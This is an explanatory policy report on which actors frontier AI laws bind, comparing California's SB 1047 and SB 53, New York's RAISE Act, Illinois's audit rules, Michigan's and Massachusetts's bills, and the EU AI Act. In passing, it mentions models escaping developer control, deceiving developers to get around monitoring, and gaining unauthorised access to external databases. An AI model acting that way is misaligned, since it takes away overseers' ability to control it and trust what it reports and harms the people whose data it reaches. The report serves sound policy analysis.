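# Which actors frontier AI laws should bind: developers, evaluators and integrators

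## Who are the actors, and what does it mean for a law to bind them?

Frontier AI laws regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They mainly address catastrophic risk, which US legislators define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures about 50 or more people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators have in mind models that help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack largely on their own, or escape their developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Part of the European Union's AI Act covers similar issues. The US Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

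Lawmakers drafting a frontier AI law must decide who has to obey it. Many companies handle a model before it reaches users, and several of them can make it safer or more dangerous.

### From the training run to the user

A company building a new frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. The firm that owns the chips and rents them out is the compute provider. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares five later state laws and bills in *Toward a Federal Framework*. None of them puts a duty on compute providers.

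The developer is the company that trains the model. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. The developer picks the data, runs the first safety tests and decides whether to release the model. Every law and bill that CSIS compares binds developers.

Before release, and sometimes afterwards, an outside body called an evaluator may test the model or examine the developer's safety practices. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is one example. Governments do similar work. CSIS lists testing agreements between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

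Other businesses start using the model once it is released. A biotechnology firm might become a modifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset and so changing its weights. Fine-tuning usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training run, but it can add abilities or remove safeguards, and the developer tested the model before its weights changed.

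A start-up that sells a contract-review tool to law firms may never touch the model's weights. Its software sends each contract to the model with instructions and shows the answer on a screen. The start-up is an integrator, and the lawyer reading the answer is the user.

One company can hold several of these roles. Google owns data centres, trains models and builds products on them. The contract-review start-up becomes a modifier when it fine-tunes the model, perhaps without realising that its legal position may have changed.

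### The compute threshold and the revenue test

Legislators need a way to distinguish frontier models from the thousands of others, and most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and is a total rather than a speed.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26 operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

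That example is right at the usual American threshold of 10^26, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used and most of the state bills copied. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25, and its basic paperwork duties start at 10^23.

Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the 10^26 threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. The count of three is almost certainly too low, because it includes no models from Google or Anthropic, and METR names both among the companies that the state laws govern. Outsiders mostly have to estimate training compute, so a regulator that relied on public lists would miss some of the companies it is meant to supervise.

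Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Through distillation, engineers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made legislators worry about this. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the final text dropped it. The EU's approach is more flexible, since its AI Office can place a model under the heavier duties even if it falls below the 10^25 threshold, or exempt one above it.

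The US states add a revenue test to the compute test. Under California's SB 53, a company that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and takes on most of the law's obligations. A laboratory with $80 million in revenue and one model above the compute threshold therefore has fewer obligations. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue and a few models below the threshold has none, because the revenue test applies only to companies that meet the compute test. According to METR's summary, the New York and Illinois laws have the same scope.

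Other bills set thresholds based on spending. Michigan's HB 4668 uses the cost of compute rather than the number of operations: more than $5 million on the model in question and more than $100 million across the developer's models over 12 months. CSIS interprets the low first figure as an attempt to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. One of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, described the target as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" in the press release announcing the bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

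### Evaluations and audits

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but an evaluation is a test of what the model can do, while an audit is a check on whether the company did what it was required to do. What an outside body needs depends on which of the two it is carrying out.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help make a nerve agent has to work with the model itself, ideally a version that its developer hasn't trained to refuse. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for developers on complying with the AI Act, lists such access among the things evaluators may need. It recommends at least twenty business days with the model before release. Even then, the results may be unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors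 intend.

An auditor works mostly from documents and interviews. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit, which METR describes as a procedural check on whether the company wrote, published and followed its safety framework and issued the required reports. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. A developer could therefore pass with a dangerous model if it ran the tests it had promised and published the results, or fail with a harmless one because it skipped a report.

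One organisation can do both jobs. Some bills would have government license or designate an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess models, developers or both. News coverage also mixes the two jobs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported in December that AI companies had promised to bring in outside auditors, but monitoring a model's safety is closer to evaluation than to anything an Illinois auditor will have to do.

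### Four ways to reach an actor

The six companies that are party to that White House promise (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reproduces a passage from the news site Semafor that calls the underlying accord "nonbinding". A company that misses the deadline may annoy the administration, but it will not have broken a law.

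The most familiar way to bind someone is a direct duty with a penalty. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the law's clauses on reporting and fines in full. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the clause on fines names only the large ones, so a smaller developer has the reporting duty without facing those fines.

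A licence or registration requirement applies earlier, because the actor may not operate until it has permission or has registered. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime. Registration is milder. From January 2027, a large frontier developer will need a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the state can charge it $1,000 for each day without one.

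Legislators can use the same tool on evaluators. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on IVOs, Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of the IVO model, and California will register auditors. Losing that status could hurt an evaluator more than a fine, because it would bar the evaluator from the work altogether.

Legislators can also restrict whom a developer may hire as an evaluator, without binding the evaluator itself. Illinois requires a developer's auditor to be competent in frontier model safety, to have no financial interest in the developer, and to charge a fee that doesn't depend on its findings. According to METR, the developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to obtain the required audit. An unqualified auditor only misses out on the contract. CSIS, however, counts third-party evaluators among the actors that Illinois binds and warns that they could face penalties too.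 METR's reading is the safer one to work from, because its summary goes through the audit provisions section by section and mentions penalties only for developers.

Finally, a contract can put pressure on an actor. Illinois lets a developer require its auditor to work on the premises, limit copying and sign a confidentiality agreement. An auditor that broke those terms would answer to the developer in a private dispute.

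If frontier law affects integrators at all, it will probably do so through their contracts with developers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act left most deployers, the companies that put AI to use, outside its "direct scope". But a developer with 15 days to report an incident to California has good reason to write a shorter deadline into its customers' contracts, so that it learns of incidents in time to report them. The contract-review start-up would then have a reporting duty that no legislature voted on, and it could lose access to the model if it ignored that duty.

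### The main laws and bills

The table is current as of early December 2026, except for the Michigan entry. The latest information on Michigan's bill is from June, when CSIS described it as far from final approval.

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the original went to two House committees on 23 July. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that Representative Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, had not formally joined the new version.

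| Law or bill | Status | Actors it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California) | Dead; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Developers, compute providers, auditors |
| SB 53 (California) | Law, in effect since 1 January 2026 | Developers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 | Developers; auditors through hiring conditions |
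| HB 4668 (Michigan) | Bill, at an early stage in June 2026 | Developers, evaluators |
| SB 813 with AB 1405 (California) | Both introduced in 2025; California will register auditors | Evaluators, through designation as IVOs (SB 813) or registration as auditors (AB 1405) |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Bill, introduced in July 2026; revised version in November | Developers, with duties that depend on size; IVOs |
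| AI Act (European Union) | Law; frontier duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Developers; modifiers, with lighter duties |

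## Why do California and New York bind only developers?

California's first frontier AI bill would have bound more actors than its current law does. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in 2024, would have put duties on developers, companies that run large computing clusters, and auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became the current law and binds only developers, as does New York's RAISE Act.

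### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan and test each model for its capacity to cause "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, developers would also have had to keep the test results for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would also have required them to have a way to shut a model down completely and, from January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year.

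Besides checking who their customers were, companies renting out computing clusters would have needed the ability to cut off any computing power a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would also have required the auditor to produce an audit report, according to the official digest, which the bill-tracking site Plural Policy reproduces.

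Pillsbury, a law firm, put the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. A developer that spent $100 million on that computing power would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems (reported by the Kiowa County Press), and worried that it might curtail innovation.

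Political resistance probably explains better than those complaints why later bills left out cluster operators and auditors. The complaints were about how SB 1047's covered models were chosen, and SB 53, which Newsom signed, kept the same 10^26 threshold. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. Legislators working on the EU AI Act never considered duties on compute providers. The shutdown requirement was among SB 1047's most controversial parts, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has one.

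After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They based their principles on "trust but verify", meaning that developers decide how to manage their risks but must disclose what they do and have it checked. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes a wider shift in state bills at the time from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

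### What SB 53 and RAISE require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mainly on a document called the frontier AI framework. In it, a large frontier developer must describe how it decides that a model has become capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about that risk. The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer, not the law, sets the safety standard, and the state can fine it for falling short. The developer can change the framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

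| Duty under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Added for large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Nothing further |
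| Honesty | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false statements about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Frontier AI framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

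A smaller developer does not face the law's civil penalties, but a safety employee who suffers retaliation can still sue it. The judge can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

The final RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. CSIS found New York's law stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and weaker on whistleblowers, who have no protection under the final law but did under an early version. New York has opened registration for large frontier developers, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

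### How outside audits became a disclosure

SB 53 mentions evaluators in two places. A large frontier developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Its transparency report for each new model must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. CSIS also reads the law as making outside evaluation optional, and reads RAISE the same way.

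The disclosure can become an obligation, because developers have to follow their own frameworks. If a developer writes that an outside laboratory will test every model for help with biological weapons before release, then skips the test to meet a launch date, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The developer would have no duty to run the test if it hadn't promised to, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the promise vague. The laboratory has no duties under the law in either case. SB 53 does make its work slightly easier, because giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer can share an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

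In the summer of 2025, SB 53 included an audit requirement. The bill already covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster when Senator Scott Wiener announced on 9 July that he was expanding it to follow the expert group's recommendations. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the expanded bill as applying to "a small number of well-resourced companies". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that month's amendments also included a $100 million revenue test and a requirement for third-party assessments. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, the only remaining part of SB 1047's shutdown rule.

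The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, explains how the audit would have worked. Each large developer would have hired an independent auditor every year to check whether it had complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would have had access to any material it reasonably needed, and the attorney general would have received the results.

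The legislature's final version of SB 53 had no audit duty or shutdown disclosure, and its revenue test had risen to $500 million. The last amendments date from 5 September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. RAISE also lost a duty along the way. Its first version required outside evaluation, but this met what CSIS called "fierce opposition", and the signed text left it out. So far, only Illinois has kept such a duty in its frontier law.

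California legislators have had the same trouble outside frontier AI. They removed audit requirements from a bill on companion chatbots and another on AI in health care. As of July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could find no enacted California law that required independent audits of AI. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill on registering auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and no professional rules for auditors. Based on this letter, the committee concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards. The problem is real, although companies that would rather avoid audits have a strong incentive to stress it.

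### The case for binding large developers

Even without the lobbying, legislators had good reasons to focus on large developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should target large companies instead of particular models or uses. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Ball is a policy analyst who later worked at the White House and has since joined OpenAI.

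Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument against regulating uses also supports exempting integrators. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have made many companies that use AI write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The company would also have struggled to answer technical questions about a system it hadn't built. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive people, the business using it is unlikely to notice and may itself be deceived.

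The developer is much better placed. It decides how to train and test the model, when to release it and who can access the weights. A duty on the developer can change those decisions before anyone else uses the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to regulating models because the legal definitions go out of date. OpenAI's o1, released in the month of the SB 1047 veto, performed better when it used more computing power to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training compute threshold. Training compute is also hard to define. Lawyers have to decide whether it includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and whether to count part of a run twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

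Some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from its model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Similarly, a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so financial regulators often supervise the whole institution. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

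Ball and Ramakrishnan draft a law covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten US firms develop frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Firms of that size can afford to write a safety framework. Start-ups would have nothing to file, and a regulator with few technical staff could focus on a few companies. California's legislators had a similar aim, and the findings in SB 53 mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

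A company might try to escape such a law by splitting into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that a split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 addresses this by combining the revenue of all companies under common control.

SB 53 and RAISE only partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. They still cover a company because it has trained a large enough model, but several of their duties concern the whole company, including its security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

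But revenue can be a poor measure of a developer's resources. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing would have only the lighter duties, even if it spent $2 billion a year on research. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, could cover such a laboratory. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that the bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over 12 months and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

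Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for binding developers, and they say a law could require large developers to have independent safety auditors, among other things. Their argument helps explain why California and New York did not bind integrators, but it gives neither state a reason to drop its audit duty.

### Can developers check themselves?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the missing audit is a serious flaw. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

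*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, replies to this kind of criticism by describing SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. Since the companies have much of the technical expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

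So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and it can punish false statements. But the law gives officials no routine power to inspect a developer's files or test its models.

Even the incident reports will leave out many incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues mention models that have gained unauthorised access to external databases. If a model broke into a hospital's records and nobody was hurt, its developer would probably not have to report it under SB 53, because most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

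Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 is incomplete and write that it should not be "the final chapter". They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government hears about serious incidents. Their reply is a convincing defence of SB 53 as a first law, but a much weaker argument against extending it.

At least one of the companies under the law wants stricter rules too. In 2024 Anthropic supported outside testing but thought the details needed years of experiment. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California may return to the idea. In December PYMNTS reported on a bill that would place independent safety auditors inside frontier AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses another bill introduced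 that month, AB 1, in the blog post *RTFB*, writing that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

### Small models that escape

Newsom's warning about small models also applies to the law he signed. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations could be more useful to someone building a weapon than a general chatbot a hundred times its size. Its developer would have no duties under either state's law.

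California's legislators acknowledge in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the thresholds itself, so a small but dangerous model would stay outside the law until the legislature acted. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

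Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large companies "may not be an adequate approach" if dangerous abilities spread to many cheap models. They would still want such regulation, because the most advanced systems will carry risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models, they argue, would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure against AI misuse.

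The problem is mainly the laws' thresholds. Requiring audits of OpenAI would do nothing about a small biology model from a company the law doesn't cover. To cover that model, legislators would have to lower the compute threshold, as the EU has done, or let a regulator designate individual models. Either way, the new duties would fall first on another developer. Duties on integrators might catch some careless uses of such a model, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to comply with requirements such as filing an impact assessment.

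### How many developers the laws reach

The two laws reach very few companies. CSIS's May 2026 count of three models points to only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok models. No newer public count seems to be available. Google and Anthropic, which that count missed, bring the total to at least four. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten US firms were at the frontier, which suggests an upper limit of about ten. That estimate is dated, however, and some of those firms may never have trained a model above the threshold. Foreign developers could add a few more, because SB 53's definition doesn't depend on where a company is based.

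Nearly all the developers these laws bind are probably large frontier developers. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which costs roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can afford that, apart from start-ups with very rich investors. As computing gets cheaper, the lighter duties will reach more companies.

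A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore four to ten developers, with very few in the lighter tier. Official figures may soon replace this estimate if New York and Illinois publish the names of the large frontier developers that register or file disclosure statements with them.

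## What do mandatory outside audits demand of developers and of auditors?

Illinois kept the outside audit that California and New York dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

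### When an Illinois audit starts and what it covers

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a laboratory that has already trained a frontier model and whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029. Its audit duty would start at the beginning of April.

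The duty to write and follow a frontier AI framework also starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. An auditor hired that month would find almost no record of compliance in Illinois, although the same companies have had to publish frameworks in California since January 2026. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer could apparently schedule its first one for late 2028 and publish the report in 2029.

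The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements about risk. The rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit leaves them out. If a developer took three weeks to report an incident that it should have reported within 72 hours, the auditor would have no duty to mention the delay unless the delay also violated the developer's own framework.

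### Whom the developer may hire

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm that has hired such specialists could qualify, but an independent researcher who has the expertise and has never hired anyone might not if the attorney general read the clause literally.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, so neither can own part of the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", but it does allow fees. A firm that earned 80% of its income from one developer could probably still audit that developer, even though it would have an obvious reason to keep the client happy.

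The developer can't offer the auditor a bonus for a clean report or withhold payment after a bad one. It can hire a different auditor the following year, and the Act doesn't require it to explain why.

### What the auditor sees and writes

The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can set security rules for this access. For example, it might require the auditor to read the results of biological-weapons tests in a room at its headquarters and forbid copying. The Act mentions materials but not models, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests would have to argue that they were necessary for judging compliance.

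The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must also describe and explain any material deviations, along with any recommendations for improvement.

It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how the developer appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance, so the audit involves more than checking that documents exist. For example, if a framework promises that the head of safety can delay a release, the auditor could check whether executives consulted that person before the last three releases.

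The report must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the methods and the information they used. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results, but no executive of the developer has to sign.

### Who sees the report

Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy online. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it has removed as far as those concerns permit.

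State officials can also request the report, but the Act again gives them a version "with redactions", so only the developer and the auditor are certain to see all of it. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. The developer must keep a complete copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

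### Can Illinois fine an auditor?

Most of these rules bind the developer, which must find a qualified auditor, avoid financial ties with it, keep its fee independent of the findings, give it access, and publish and store the report. The Act words three rules as duties of the auditor, which must follow generally accepted auditing standards, be competent, and produce a report with the required contents.

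CSIS is therefore right that Illinois gives evaluators obligations, but the enacted text doesn't support its warning that they could face penalties for breaking them. The penalty clause, Section 25(a), applies to "a large frontier developer" and doesn't mention auditors. The Act's daily fine for missing disclosure statements is unrelated to audits. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under Section 25, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. CSIS may have relied on an earlier draft, since it also describes a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents in Illinois, while the final text sets 72 hours.

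An auditor's mistakes could still cost the developer money. A developer breaks the law if it fails to have an audit performed "as required by subsection (d)", which sets out the auditor's qualifications and the report's contents. If the auditor had no relevant experience, or left out the section on conflicts of interest, the attorney general could argue that the required audit had never happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

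A careful developer will probably copy the Act's requirements into the auditor's contract and demand compensation if the auditor doesn't meet them. The Act also leaves existing legal remedies in place, so an auditor who knowingly certified a false report might face a fraud claim, though neither risk comes from the Act's own penalties.

The developer pays for evidence that the state can use against it. A developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a separate violation, and a report describing such a failure must go to the attorney general.

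The Act offers one way to avoid a separate Illinois audit. The emergency management agency can designate a federal law as equivalent, and a developer that complies with that law then counts as complying with the Illinois one. The federal law must require outside audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, and Congress has passed no such law.

### Michigan's version

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would also require a yearly audit, but with looser rules about who can do it.

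| Point | Illinois SB 315 | Michigan HB 4668 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026, already past |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with Section 10? | Has the developer followed its safety protocol? |
| Auditor's expertise | Competence, including experience of employing or contracting with safety experts | At least one compliance expert and one technical expert |
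| Financial independence | No financial interest on either side; pay can't depend on results | No rule beyond hiring a "reputable" third party |
| Signature and account of methods | Required | No rule |
| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 90 days of its completion |
| Redactions | The developer makes them | The auditor may make them |
| Attorney general's access | Redacted copy | Complete copy on request |
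| Fines | Large frontier developers only | Large developers only |

Michigan's bill would usefully require the auditor to identify any part of a developer's safety protocol that was too vague to check. If a developer promised to run "appropriate" tests before release, the auditor could report that nobody could tell whether it had kept the promise. Illinois has no such requirement, so a developer there can more easily pass an audit by promising little.

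Michigan's bill would also give the attorney general more information. An auditor who redacted the report would have to keep the original for at least five years, let the attorney general inspect it, and explain the redactions in the published version. These duties bind the auditor, as does the rule on having the right experts. But the bill's section on fines covers only violations by "a large developer", so CSIS's warning about penalties doesn't apply to this bill either.

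Independence is the bill's weak point. A developer could hire an auditor in which it owned shares, as long as the auditor was reputable.

HB 4668 is unlikely to become law in its present form. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced it on 24 June 2025, and Bloomberg Government published *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) less than three weeks later. LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session* shows that a committee reported the bill on 11 September 2025 and that it was referred again a week later. The two-year session is almost over.

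The bill also has local critics. The Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach* predicts that HB 4668 and a companion bill on AI crimes would drive AI development out of the state. That seems doubtful for HB 4668, because its definition of a large developer doesn't depend on where a company is based, so a company couldn't escape it by moving.

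### Massachusetts would test the models too

Section 164 of the Massachusetts Senate's economic development bill would require compliance audits and also have outside experts test the models themselves. The wording comes from amendment 471, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). *Economic Development Bill*, a summary by state senator Will Brownsberger, also lists both requirements.

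The yearly audit closely follows the one in Illinois. The testing starts with a new risk report, which a large frontier developer would have to publish at least every 180 days. The report would cover the models the developer has released and any much more capable ones it uses internally. For each type of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to estimate how much risk remained after its safeguards, and show enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.

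The developer would have to hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. Even without a new report, an evaluation would be required at least every 120 days, or about three times a year. Several evaluators could share the work. For example, one could test whether a model helps users build biological weapons, and another whether it helps them carry out cyberattacks.

An evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable frontier models and to unredacted documents, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. It would also review the developer's risk report, judging whether the redactions were appropriate and identifying any claims it disagreed with.

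Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it scores above 50% on a multiple-choice virology test, and its new model scores 40%. An Illinois auditor would check that the developer ran the test, recorded the score and applied its own limit. A Massachusetts evaluator could object that the test doesn't measure practical help in a laboratory, run a better one, and publicly disagree that the risk is low.

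Audits can find problems that model tests would miss, such as a skipped annual framework review or a head of safety with no real authority. That is a good reason to require both audits and tests, at least for companies that can afford them.

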